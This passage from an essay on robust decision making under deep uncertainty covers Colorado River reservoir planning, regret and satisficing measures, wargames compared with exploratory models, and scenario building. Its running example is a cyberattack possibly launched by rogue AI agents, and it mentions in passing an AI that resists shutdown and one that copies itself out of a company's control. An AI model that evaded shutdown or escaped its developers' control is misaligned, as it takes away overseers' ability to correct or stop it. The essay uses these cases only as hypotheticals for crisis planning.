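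The strategies included No Action, Supply Driven and Maximum Operational Flexibility. The agency measured robustness as the share of futures in which a strategy met a goal, an approach called satisficing. One goal was to keep Lake Powell, a reservoir on the Arizona–Utah border, above 3,500 feet in every month. Its dam cannot generate power below 3,490 feet.

The Bureau of Reclamation used PRIM to find out when a strategy would miss a goal, testing one measure of river flow at a time so that the results would be easy to interpret. Under the Supply Driven rules, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a ten-year drought. Flow in the driest decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The agency concludes that these rules can reasonably be expected to miss the goal unless future conditions are wetter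 than recent ones.

The conclusion combines a result about the model with a measurement of the river. It gives people who disagree about the probability of another such drought a specific number to discuss, though it does not estimate that probability. The reservoir model also has an advantage over most models of conflict, because a reservoir's level depends mainly on how much water enters and leaves it. The deepest uncertainty in the reservoir model is about its inputs. In an AI emergency, analysts would also be unsure how the parts of the model affect each other, such as how an AI responds when officials try to shut it down.

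Much of the work took place outside the model. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) describes two and a half years of consultation over the range of alternatives. The agency also put a tool online for people to design their own rules and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies. The tool played a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility option. The agency kept this approach for the final statement. In *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses*, Callihan (2026) reports that the agency also tests each alternative over 400 flow sequences.

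### Strategies that adapt

Once analysts know the conditions under which a strategy fails, they can revise it to respond to those conditions as they appear. Lempert describes an adaptive strategy as combining near-term actions, trends to monitor, and contingency actions to take if those trends reach certain levels. The strategy under test is then a rule for choosing actions, which the computer applies separately in each future.

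In an earlier study, published in 2012, the Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River tested strategies of this kind in 23,508 futures. Under the existing rules, Lake Mead was likely to fall too low if long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The researchers put together four portfolios of projects, such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set values, the manager started the next project in the portfolio, so the same strategy led to many projects in dry futures and few in wet ones.

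Evan Bloom, a doctoral researcher at RAND, compared these adaptive strategies with two fixed ones. Keeping the existing rules led to the most regret in dry futures, because too little new supply was available. Carrying out every project led to the most regret in wet futures, because much of the investment was unnecessary. The adaptive strategies were more balanced. Among them, using triggers that started projects at the first signs of trouble reduced the number of futures in which the system missed its objectives, but widened the range of possible costs.

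Even the adaptive strategies failed in the driest futures. Bloom's analysis suggested that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is about 30 percent or more, the projects in the study will probably not be enough. The states would then need to consider larger changes, such as water markets and new pricing.

The invented cyberattack also allows an adaptive strategy. Officials could isolate their systems immediately, then confront or cooperate with China once investigators identify the attacker. Suppose the delay makes the response slightly less effective, so that this strategy is worth 75 if China did it and 65 if terrorists or a rogue AI did it. It then meets the threshold of 65 in all three futures, and its maximum regret is only 10. But these values hold only if investigators find the right culprit in time. If they blamed a rogue AI for a Chinese attack, officials would switch to the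 strategy that is worth 10. Analysts testing the adaptive strategy would therefore have to treat the speed and accuracy of the investigation as uncertainties too.

### The dispute over robustness measures

Specialists disagree about what robustness means, and Kwakkel gives two definitions. A plan can be robust if deep uncertainty has little effect on its expected performance, or if it leaves little cause for regret however the future turns out. These definitions can conflict, and insensitivity to uncertainty is valuable only if the performance is also good enough. In the invented example, a strategy worth 10 against every attacker would be completely insensitive to the uncertainty but would have a regret of 60 or more in every future.

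Decision theorists have proposed several other rules for choosing without probabilities, and each strategy in the table wins under at least one of them. Abraham Wald's rule selects the strategy with the best worst case, which is hardening, at 55. Laplace's rule treats all futures as equally likely and also selects hardening, with an average of about 58 against 52 for cooperation and 35 for confrontation. A rule that counts the futures in which each strategy is best selects cooperation, which is best in two of the three. Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of each strategy's best and worst values, and it selects confrontation if the weight on the best value is above 5/7.

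Another problem with regret is that it depends on which strategies the analysts included. In the table, confrontation and cooperation tie with a maximum regret of 70. Suppose the analysts add a fourth strategy, worth 100 against a rogue AI and nothing against anyone else. Confrontation's maximum regret rises to 95, while cooperation's stays at 70. Cooperation now ranks higher because of a strategy that officials may not intend to use. Satisficing avoids this problem, but its results depend on the threshold. Some analysts combine the two by counting the futures in which regret stays below a limit, but they then have to justify that limit.

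Practitioners of robust decision making generally accept that no measure is best for every problem, and they often choose one with the parties while framing the decision. The Bureau of Reclamation chose satisficing because experts could set suitable goals for each resource, from hydropower to fish, and because a pass-or-fail measure suits the search for failure conditions. Choosing a measure to fit the problem is reasonable if the parties do it before they see the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever measure favors the strategy they already wanted.

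Analysts can also check whether their conclusion holds under a different measure. *Reopening California*, a study of strategies for lifting COVID-19 restrictions, ranked the strategies by the 75th percentile of regret. Using the maximum or the average instead could change the rankings, but it did not change the main conclusion that strategies of constant caution were dominated. A strategy is dominated if another does at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one.

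The invented table would not pass this check, so officials would have to argue for a particular measure and threshold. This is easiest when the threshold is physical, like the water level at which Lake Powell's dam stops generating power. For an AI crisis, officials would first have to agree on how much damage they could accept.

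## How a strategic game differs from an exploratory computer model

The studies of carbon taxes and the Colorado River used computer programs to calculate the results of each strategy in each future. In a game, people work out most of those results. Writers on gaming still regard a game as a kind of model. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) describes it as one and warns that every model leaves out much of reality. The game designer Volko Ruhnke calls conflict games "purposeful simplifications" of human interactions. Hanley's *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (2017) classes both wargames and computer simulations of combat as experiments on a model instead of on reality.

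### Matching the parts

If a game is a model, its parts should correspond to those of a computer model. The table compares the two using the XLRM list from robust decision making. The examples come from Robot Insurgency, the RAND game about a cyberattack that turns out to have been launched by rogue AI agents.

| Part of a computer model | Counterpart in a game | Example from Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
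| Uncertainties (X) | The scenario, and new information that reaches the players during the game | Who launched the cyberattack |
| Policy levers (L) | The moves open to the players | What to recommend to the president |
| Relationships (R) | Adjudication, and the reactions of other players | Hardly any, since the designers wrote both turns in advance |
| Measures of success (M) | The standards by which players or analysts judge the result | The aims that the players discuss |
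| Results of a run | The final situation and the record of the discussion | The recommendations and the notes |

The row for policy levers is ambiguous because analysts can treat a move either as a strategy under test, and ask what it leads to, or as simulated behavior, and ask whether people in that position would really do it. Suppose the players in Robot Insurgency recommend disconnecting networks. Analysts can ask whether that strategy works, or they can treat the recommendation as behavior, which suggests that officials might choose this option under pressure whether or not it works.

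In a computer model, the analyst enters the strategy as an input, and separate rules such as Ivan 1 generate everyone else's behavior. In a game, the players supply both the strategy and the behavior. If analysts order a team to carry out a fixed strategy, they learn little about what officials would choose, but if they let the team choose, it may abandon the strategy they wanted to test.

In *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (1996), Edward Parson, an environmental policy specialist then at Harvard, considers it essential that participants in such exercises be both inquirers and objects of study. The exercise would be a psychological experiment if they were only objects of study, and a seminar or a committee if they were only inquirers.

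### Players are not written assumptions

An analyst who doubts a rule in a program can read it, change it and run the program again, but cannot do the same with a player. RAND's analysts had to state what Ivan 1 and Ivan 2 would each do when they wrote them, while a former ambassador who plays China brings assumptions that she may never have put into words.

RAND learned in the 1950s how hard it is to write such rules. Two of its divisions built rival versions of a Cold War Game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematical version failed because its designers could not turn human behavior into useful and accurate entries for game theory matrices. The Social Science Division's version, in which people played the governments, was highly successful in that universities adopted it. Its adoption is evidence that the game was practical and interesting to play, but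 not that the players behaved as real governments would.

The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the underlying difficulty in a passage that Hanley quotes. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions and velocities of a system's parts determine everything it will do later. In most military operations, a description of the present state can at best determine the probabilities of later states. But commanders act on their plans and on what they think the enemy is planning, so Koopman asked how much of a commander's mind the description of the present state must include.

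Most simulations assume that the next state depends only on the present one, not on how the system got there (the Markov property). As Hanley points out, this means that nobody in the simulation learns from experience. Players in a strategic game do learn, so a team that has fallen for one false intelligence report will probably distrust the next.

For the same reason, a group cannot replay a game unchanged. Restarting a program restores its initial state exactly, but players who returned to the first turn of Robot Insurgency would already know who carried out the attack. A new group would not know, but it would consist of different people. Either way, the second run would differ from the first in more than the condition the designers meant to change.

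According to a summary on the blog A Horse of Peas (2007), Parson concluded in the 1996 book chapter *What Can You Learn from a Game?* that games are unsuitable for most experiments because researchers cannot easily repeat them in controlled ways. This limitation applies more to complex games about new problems than to simple negotiation exercises.

Some computer models also produce a different result each time because they contain random events. But their builders have specified the probabilities and can run the models thousands of times. Games are too expensive to repeat that often. Robalino and Lempert's study used 6,444 runs, and matching that number with 12-player games would mean filling 77,328 seats.

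A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of how often groups would make a given choice, even when the results are unanimous. Suppose five groups play the same scenario and all recommend cooperating with China. If only 55 percent of comparable groups would do so, five out of five would still happen about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with anything from a modest majority to near-universal agreement, and it is no evidence about whether cooperating would work.

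Hanley observes that campaign simulations also contain human decisions, which their builders fix in advance through the code and the choice of inputs. He cites research by Barry Watts on air combat in Korea and Vietnam, which found that 80 to 90 percent of the pilots who lost their aircraft to an attacker did not see the attacker until it was too late to react. A simulation that mainly compared radars and missiles would have left this out. Players in a game can do things that a modeler never thought to include, because nobody has specified their behavior in advance.

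### The model in the adjudicator's head

An adjudicator has to use some model, even if it is only a rough idea of how the world works. In the nineteenth century, Prussian officers tried to write their models down as rigid rules for calculating the outcomes of engagements. Hanley writes that looser methods, which relied on the game director's judgment, became more popular as wargaming spread to other countries.

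When a game director rules that disconnecting networks has stopped a rogue AI, the director is relying on beliefs about how fast the AI copies itself and how many machines have stayed online. The director may never state these beliefs and may apply different ones the next time, whereas in a computer model they would be in the code, where a critic could find them.

A climate game that Parson ran in July 1995 shows how easily an adjudicator's assumption can look like a result. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes the game, in which 25 people from 16 countries met at a research institute in Austria to play the leaders of the United States, the European Union, Russia and China. The first day was set in an imagined 2005 in which a climate treaty was failing. The American team proposed that willing countries form a small club and review one another's policies. The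 European team wanted binding targets with sanctions. By the end of the day, they had agreed only on a vague compromise.

The second day was set in 2020, and the designers revised its scenario in light of the first day. They stipulated that rich countries had formed a Climate Club, largely along American lines, and that growth in these countries' emissions had slowed substantially, "whether through this process or for other reasons".

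The designers wrote the slowdown into the scenario and deliberately left its cause open, so the record of the second day does not show that the club worked. Parson does not claim that it did, and he explicitly excluded prediction and hypothesis testing from the exercise's goals.

Designers can reduce the adjudicator's influence by having a computer model calculate some of the consequences. *Models of Models* also recommends using computer models to set a game's starting conditions and evaluate its rules. But such a model helps only if the players accept it. Parson's teams had access to Minicam, a program that projected energy use, warming and economic costs for each region. They barely used it on the first day. On the second day, two teams ran it to show that someone else was the main source of the problem.

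Only the Chinese team tried to use Minicam to decide what it wanted. The players asked how much climate change would harm China, but the program estimated damage with a single simple formula for each region, and they did not believe its estimates. Since nothing else persuaded them that the harm would be serious, they decided that China did not care much about climate change and took a hard line in the negotiations. Their position depended partly on a formula in the software, so it is not simply a finding about Chinese interests.

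Adjudication can also be dishonest. Parson cites a report that rigged naval wargames misled senior Japanese decision makers into authorizing the Battle of Midway.

### Outcomes and discoveries

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what analysts conclude from a game. Parson describes two Cold War games that led to very different kinds of conclusion. In an exercise about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realized that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel readily available as people had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene, which is an acceptable substitute. In a US Air Force game, the director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively against military targets and force the Soviet Union to make concessions, without setting off a general nuclear war.

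Anyone could check the point about kerosene after the game by finding out how much Tehran held and whether military aircraft could fly on it. The point does not depend on how well anybody played or how the game ended. The director's conclusion, however, depended on who played the Soviet leaders and who ruled on the moves. Another Soviet team might have retaliated with everything it had, and no study of the game's record could establish what the real leaders in Moscow would have done.

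An outcome here is what happened in the game, such as an agreement, a victory or a disaster, and it depends on the particular players and adjudicator. A discovery is an option, uncertainty or criterion that the analysts had missed and can examine by other means after the game. A single run can produce a discovery, just as a single run of a computer model can refute the claim that something cannot happen.

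Many results contain some of both. In 1990, a British health authority simulated a reform that would turn parts of the National Health Service into purchasers of hospital care. When money ran short, the players representing purchasers pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. Parson reports that this revealed an unanticipated need to agree on measures of quality before the reform began. The game could not show how often real purchasers would behave like this. But planners who had been thinking mainly about budgets now had another criterion, and they could look for evidence on it from other countries' health systems.

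The climate exercise produced a funding figure that depended heavily on the game and an idea that can more easily be judged apart from it. On the second day, the Chinese team invited the other countries to invest between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion over 20 years in modernizing Chinese industry, in exchange for cheap emission cuts. The American team had proposed a fund of $1 billion. In the final minutes, the teams agreed on $9 billion for a three-year trial. That figure is weak evidence of what governments would pay, because the approaching end of the session did much to determine it. The idea was a public fund that matches private investment. The players liked it because they would not have to calculate the extra cost of each climate project, and economists could assess that argument without knowing who had made it.

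Such discoveries are less common than gaming enthusiasts might hope. Parson judged that few of the ideas from those two days were very new and that only three contributed even modestly to the policy debate. He thought the exercise was more useful for clarifying the arguments for and against existing proposals.

Parson warns that an apparent insight from a game may be wrong, already well known, or a product of some arbitrary feature of the exercise. In *Adding Shots on Target*, Bartels (2017) therefore suggests treating a game's results as hypotheses. If an opponent in a game makes a surprising but effective move, for instance, researchers can look for signs of it in the real opponent's military doctrine and past behavior, or ask a larger group of experts how likely it is. Such checks also answer Hodges's objection to claims of insight from bad models, because the researchers learn something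 about the world.

### New rows and columns, but few values

In a table of strategies and futures, like the invented one for the cyberattack, a new option adds a row, a new uncertainty adds a column, and a new criterion requires new values in every cell.

Suppose a player who has worked in software points out that the attackers may already be inside the systems that officials plan to harden, which adds a fourth future. Assume that in this future confronting China would be worth 5 and cooperating with China would be worth 75, but nobody in the room can say how well hardening would do. Analysts can still work out when the missing value matters. Hardening keeps the lowest maximum regret as long as it is worth more than 5 in the new future. But if officials require a value of at least 50 in every future, hardening fails if it is worth less than 50 in this one. Officials using that threshold would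 have reason to ask security engineers for an estimate before relying on hardening.

Playing the new future would be a poor way to get that estimate. The adjudicator might announce that the hardened systems had failed, and the players would then have to deal with the disaster, but the failure would only be the adjudicator's guess. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* offers the rule of thumb that people who want a number should generally choose another method. RAND adds that a wargame cannot prove a theory. Too many variables change at once to draw firm conclusions about causes, and what happens in a game may not apply outside it.

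The case for using a game to fill in values is strongest when results depend mainly on how people react to one another. An analyst cannot calculate from engineering data whether China would accept an offer of cooperation. Parson argues that exercises in which people act in their roles' interests offer more useful insight into such questions than speculation does, even speculation by the same people. Hanley, drawing on older work about expert prediction, argues that analysts can treat an expert's judgment as data and the expert's reliability as part of the theory, and that the usual safeguards of science then apply to both.

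This argument is convincing where experts have a track record that others can check. Nobody has a track record of predicting how governments respond to a rogue AI, so analysts would have to guess how reliable each player is. A game may still show that China might plausibly refuse and what reasons its leaders might give. That is reason enough to include the refusal in the analysis, but not to say how likely it is.

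### Experience and evidence

Perla and McGrady, by contrast, think games are valuable because they change the people who play them. They call a game a "story-living experience" that engages the brain in ways closer to real life than reading a novel or watching a video does. Players are responsible for what happens, so they feel some of the stress that leaders feel in a disaster. Perla and McGrady believe that this helps leaders cope with a later crisis, even if the details differ from those of the game.

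Perla and McGrady base part of their case on research about fiction. Psychologists have proposed that readers first believe everything they read and then reject what is untrue, and that they do this less thoroughly when they do not have to act on the information. In one experiment, students who read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president than students who read a plain one. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", but say it fits their own experience of emerging from a good novel or game.

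They also describe how President Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's novel about biological terrorism. The novel affected him more than anything he had learned on the subject from official sources, and he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. The White House ran a wargame on the subject at about the same time. Clinton then called a special cabinet meeting and asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism.

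A vivid experience can persuade people of something false as easily as of something true, which is a problem for an analyst. Perla and McGrady acknowledge this when they write that players internalize a game "for good or ill". Parson lists vividness among the main dangers of gaming because it makes people too confident in lessons from a tiny sample of complicated events. He adds that decision makers generalize just as freely from striking historical cases and their own careers, and that a game at least lets them work through a problem again under different conditions.

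The evidence that games prepare leaders for real crises is mixed. Perla and McGrady mention the Navy's games before the Second World War and one that the Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which does not seem to have helped the agency respond effectively to Hurricane Katrina. Perla and McGrady say that a game can succeed because of its particular subject and players, or fail because of poor design or faulty facts, which makes their theory difficult to test against individual cases.

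The two accounts are compatible because Perla and McGrady are interested in what the players remember, while an analyst is interested in what the game's record can justify to people who were not there. Emotional involvement may even help the analyst, because players who take a situation seriously are more likely to notice a missing option. But the players then have to step back and examine the experience. The chapter that A Horse of Peas summarizes calls a "sober, critical postsimulation debriefing" essential to what people learn. In the debriefing, participants ask whether the problem was realistic, what would have happened if they had decided differently, and whether the lessons apply elsewhere.

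### Davis's model-game-model method

If games are good at finding options and models are good at testing them, analysts can use one after the other. Davis, who had directed RAND's work on automated wargaming, set out a method for this called "model-game-model". *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (Davis, 2017) recommends it for problems where a model already captures considerable knowledge but may not cover all the issues and options that real decision makers must consider.

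The method begins with a model of the problem. *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis* (Davis, 2022) relates gaming to two forms of this model, a conceptual model and a highly simplified computer model. Analysts then design a game around questions that the model may answer badly, compare what the players do and say with the model, and revise the model where it falls short. The improved model can then support multiscenario analysis, and further games can follow.

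Davis tried the method on planning for a crisis on the Korean peninsula. He and his colleagues first developed a model based on theory, then designed a wargame to explore qualitative matters, including the available options, the criteria for judging them and the main uncertainties. They ran the game in Seoul. An author's note in *Nuclear-Use Cases for Contemplating Crisis and Conflict on the Korean Peninsula* describes it as a nuclear-crisis game held in 2016. The game confirmed many aspects of the model but exposed shortcomings, and the analysts added options and considerations to the model. Davis presents this as one complete cycle, with more planned.

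The three matters that the Seoul game explored correspond to the rows, columns and measures of a strategy table. Davis did not design the game to estimate how well each option would perform. Its additions to the model are a firmer result than its confirmation of the model, since it took only one group of players to think of them. Knowledgeable people in Seoul found much of the model sensible or acted as it implied, but they may have learned about North Korea from the same sources as the modelers, and the game would not have revealed any mistakes they shared.

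Bartels describes in more detail a similar exchange between game and model, from a RAND project on conflict in space. The researchers had sketched a game-theoretic model of when countries escalate, and planned a program that could examine thousands of cases. Before paying for it, they asked experts to manage a space crisis in a short game without a computer. The model implied, for example, that players would become more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage. In the game, the experts did repeatedly escalate because they thought they had to "appear strong".

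The players also took actions with little operational purpose in order to signal their intentions to the other side. The model had left out signaling, and the researchers knew as soon as they heard about it that it had to be included. There was also a real chance that the predicted behavior would not appear in the game, so the game was a test in a limited sense, though of how experts act in a game and not of how governments act in a war.

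In RAND's games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states, the players themselves had to revise their ideas. They repeatedly realized that the Baltic capitals are so close to the Russian border that defending forces would have to be in place before an attack. Researchers could check this with a map and a table of marching speeds, and other studies later examined specific military capabilities in more detail.

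Davis's method is one version of a broader practice. CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021) adds field exercises to games and analysis. In this scheme, games raise questions for analysts, analysts supply theories for games, and exercises with real forces show analysts and those who run games what is practical.

### When no model exists at the start

Davis says other methods are more useful when no good model exists initially, when the main aim is to find ideas that break with current thinking, or when it is crucial that people with a stake in the problem help develop the model from the outset.

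AI crises appear to belong to the first group. Models exist for parts of the problem, such as power grids and the spread of malicious software, but no established model connects these parts with an AI that resists being shut down, or with governments that may blame one another for what the AI does. AI crises may also fit Davis's other exceptions, because officials have little experience with them and private companies run many of the systems involved.

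Starting with a model could even do harm, which is a reason to play a game first and build the model afterward. Parson argues that building a formal model forces modelers to decide early what the problem is, and that they may do so without examining the choice. They then risk getting precise answers to the wrong questions. A team that began studying an AI crisis with a model of cyberattacks might never consider that officials could negotiate with the AI, or that the public might side with it.

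However, Davis's exception is less restrictive than it looks, because the first model can be very small. For Robot Insurgency, it might contain only how quickly the rogue agents double and how many days officials take to disconnect networks. If the agents double every day, a seven-day delay multiplies them by 2^7, or 128. A game could then show what determines the delay. The players might refuse to act until hospitals can work offline, or until China agrees to disconnect at the same time. Analysts would add these conditions to the model and run it again.

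A group can also apply the logic of robust decision making without a computer model. Steven Popper, a co-author of *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, wrote about this approach in 2019. Several of the steps require only discussion. The group can frame the decision, ask what would have to be true for a favored strategy to fail, and revise the strategy.

The group lacks the relationships that determine how each strategy performs in each future, so its members have to supply them by judgment. They could discuss the nine cells of the invented table in an afternoon, but not thousands of cells. An algorithm such as PRIM would therefore have no large set of runs to search, and the group would have to propose the conditions for failure itself. Its members may also judge similar cases differently, which a program avoids by applying the same rules in every future. A program can also reveal consequences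 that its authors had not foreseen, while a group filling in a table mostly writes down what its members already expect.

Analysts can at least expose the inconsistency by asking separate groups to judge the same cells. Suppose one group scores hardening at 60 against a rogue AI and another scores it at 30. With a threshold of 50, the groups disagree about whether the strategy fails, and analysts should find out which assumption about the AI or the networks divides them rather than average the scores. If both groups say 60, that shows only that they share a view of how hardening would work.

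## Choosing the plausible set, and whether probabilities can be left out

In the invented cyberattack, hardening looked like the safest choice only because the table included a future in which China launched the attack. Without that column, cooperation is better in both remaining futures, worth 70 against 60 for hardening if terrorists did it and 75 against 55 if a rogue AI did. Officials would then choose cooperation whether they go by regret, a threshold or the worst case, even though they have learned nothing new about the attack and changed none of the values.

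Every claim that a strategy is robust is relative to the plausible set, which is all the futures that analysts choose to test it against. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should give first priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the path to AGI, "regardless of the course it takes". To test such a strategy, analysts would first have to decide which courses to include.

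### Four ways to build the set

The usual way to choose the plausible futures is to ask experts. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe a typical workshop in which a small group chooses the factors that distinguish one future from another. The group often picks the two that seem most uncertain, combines them into four themes, and writes three to five narratives. Experts tend to favor the futures that feel most familiar (tunnel vision) and to stay close to the first assumption they hear (anchoring). Scenario planning is meant to counteract both biases, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

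Experts can also miss futures that fall between their specialties. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies treat each category of hazard separately and have no explicit triggers for cases that cross categories. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is.

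A second way is to list conditions and combine them systematically. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, sketches a crisis over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. China might blockade chip exports, blockade the supplies that chipmakers need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed by their owner, defended by the military, captured intact, or left idle because the staff stay home. That makes 12 combinations, not counting differences in what the US government has done to prepare.

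Analysts then have to discard the combinations that make no sense, and those that remain cannot include a condition that nobody listed. Robalino and Lempert could also discard any future in which their simulation failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history, but AI crises have no such record. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the established methods for checking consistency produce end states, not sequences of events. Officials who disconnect networks before they identify an attacker face a different problem from officials who disconnect them afterward, even if both end up with the same networks offline.

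Software can at least generate the sequences in large numbers. In Polyscene, analysts describe the actors, their starting relationships, the events that can happen, and what each event requires and changes. They can also rule out whole sequences. For example, a simplified version of Shell's 1972 oil-crisis scenarios excludes any sequence in which an embargo stays in force after the oil producers' cartel has split. The program then finds every distinct outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events.

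Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene on six countries, using their relationships as of January 1, 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios, and across them five of the pairs go to war. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and each ends one of the scenarios. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. But random choice is a weak comparison, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 knew which of the countries were hostile to each other, and the researchers built the program after the wars had started. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included its blockage in March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

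Polyscene does not rank its scenarios by likelihood, but its limit of five events excludes any future that needs more, however likely, and it can only use types of event that someone has described. Automated methods can also produce more scenarios than officials can absorb. *Seeing the forest for the scenarios*, a study of energy planning, cites one project that found 441 ways for Europe to become carbon neutral and another that generated 1,968 designs for a renewable European electricity system. Scenario discovery can condense such a set only if a model supplies a result for each future.

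The fourth way is to invite critics and require each to add a future that breaks the favored strategy. Bankes uses a similar method, which he calls a challenge set. Once a strategy copes with every future in the set, people and search algorithms look for new futures that would defeat it, and if no strategy copes, they look for new strategies. In the cyberattack example, a critic who knew Chinese military planning would probably restore the missing column.

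Critics are good at finding a weakness in one strategy, but they may leave the alternatives unexamined. They also distort any count of successes. If a strategy succeeds in 90 of 100 futures and critics add 20 in which it fails, its success rate drops from 90 to 75 percent only because they searched for failures.

It's also unclear when the critics should stop, since somebody can nearly always think of something worse. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* notes that characterizing the worst case is usually impractical when even typical cases are poorly understood. It instead uses info-gap theory, which measures how wrong the estimates can be before the result becomes unacceptable. This avoids the search for a worst case, but it requires a starting estimate, and analysts may pay little attention to futures very different from that estimate.

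### Plausibility as a probability judgment

Polyscene defines a plausible scenario as one that can happen, whether or not it is likely. Taken literally, this would include almost anything. A meteorite could hit Los Angeles during the cyberattack, but no sensible analyst would include that, because it is too improbable. So analysts who say they are working without probabilities have already used them to decide which futures to include. The objection to robust decision making is that analysts make this rough judgment once, then hide everything else that people know about how likely the futures are.

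The cyberattack example shows how leaving out a future can hide a judgment about its probability. Suppose officials consider terrorists and a rogue AI equally likely, and let *p* be the probability that China was responsible. Hardening then has a higher expected value than cooperation when 50*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 3/13 (about 23 percent). Officials who drop the China future and choose cooperation are acting as if that probability were below 23 percent, without having to state or defend the number.

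Counting futures can also hide a judgment about how much weight each one deserves. Suppose analysts split the rogue AI future into three, according to whether the AI came from an American, Chinese or European laboratory, and keep all the values the same. Before the split, hardening had the higher average, at about 58 to 52. Across the resulting five futures, cooperation leads by 61 to 57, because the analysts have unintentionally counted the rogue AI future three times. Splitting a future can also change the share of futures in which a strategy passes a threshold.

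Many decision analysts conclude that people should state their probabilities openly, and that they always can. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person's probabilities can be inferred from the bets she would accept. An analyst might offer an official a choice between a ticket that pays $100 if China launched the attack and one that pays $100 if a spinning wheel stops on red. The analyst adjusts the size of the red area until the official has no preference between the tickets. If red then covers 30 percent of the wheel, her probability that China launched the attack is 30 percent.

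De Finetti also gave a reason for keeping such numbers consistent. If an official gives a 60 percent probability to China being responsible and 60 percent to China not being responsible, she should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if China is responsible, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose $20. Leonard Savage, whom Bankes credits with the regret measure, later proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if she had probabilities and maximized expected value on some scale. Probabilities also let officials estimate how much it would be worth to wait for better evidence.

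These arguments show that an official can produce a number, but not that the number is based on any knowledge of AI. She will settle on some size for the red area even if she is guessing.

Bankes gives two other reasons why the standard method would not have worked at the carmaker he advised. First, its managers could not have supplied a probability for every combination of assumptions. Even ten yes-or-no conditions can require 1,023 separate probabilities if each condition may depend on the others. Second, the managers had favorite programs, and Bankes expected them to bias their answers, consciously or not, until the calculation recommended the "correct" one. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust when both experts and officials are sure to be surprised.

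### Letting probabilities in late

A compromise is to calculate a threshold first, then ask only for the probabilities that matter. In the cyberattack, officials would need to judge only whether the chance that China was responsible is above or below 23 percent. A strict decision analyst can accept this, since the threshold comes from an expected-value calculation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many probabilities to ask for and when.

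This doesn't stop people from gaming the analysis. Once everyone knows the threshold is 23 percent, an official who wants to cooperate with China can put her estimate at 20. But she has to defend that number to colleagues who know which policy it supports. In a calculation with a thousand inputs, they might not notice the bias.

A more serious weakness is that analysts can't calculate a threshold for a future they have left out. Probabilities assigned after the set is chosen help people weigh the futures in it, but can't correct the decision about which futures to include.

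Fisheries scientists test rules for setting catches on many models of a fish stock, which they divide into two sets, as *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* explains. The reference set covers the most important uncertainties with highly plausible models, and the robustness set is for further tests. Scientists who combine several models can also weight them by plausibility. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a related problem with outcomes that are unlikely but very damaging. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes how the panel has drawn on methods for deep uncertainty to include information that matters for policy even if scientists have little confidence in it. For an AI crisis, the reference set could include a cyberattack that officials blame on the wrong country, and stranger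 possibilities could go in the robustness set.

The decision analysts are right that including a future in the plausible set is a probability judgment, and robustness analysts should say so and give their reasons. But this doesn't mean that every future needs its own probability. An official may be confident that the chance of Chinese responsibility is at least 30 percent without knowing whether it is 40 or 70, and here that is enough to prefer hardening to cooperation. If she can only say that it is between 10 and 50 percent, the range includes the threshold at which the preferred strategy changes, and making her name a single number would hide her uncertainty about which strategy is better. She could then reasonably choose the strategy with less regret, although the analysis doesn't require her to.

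### Whether AI crises are deeply uncertain

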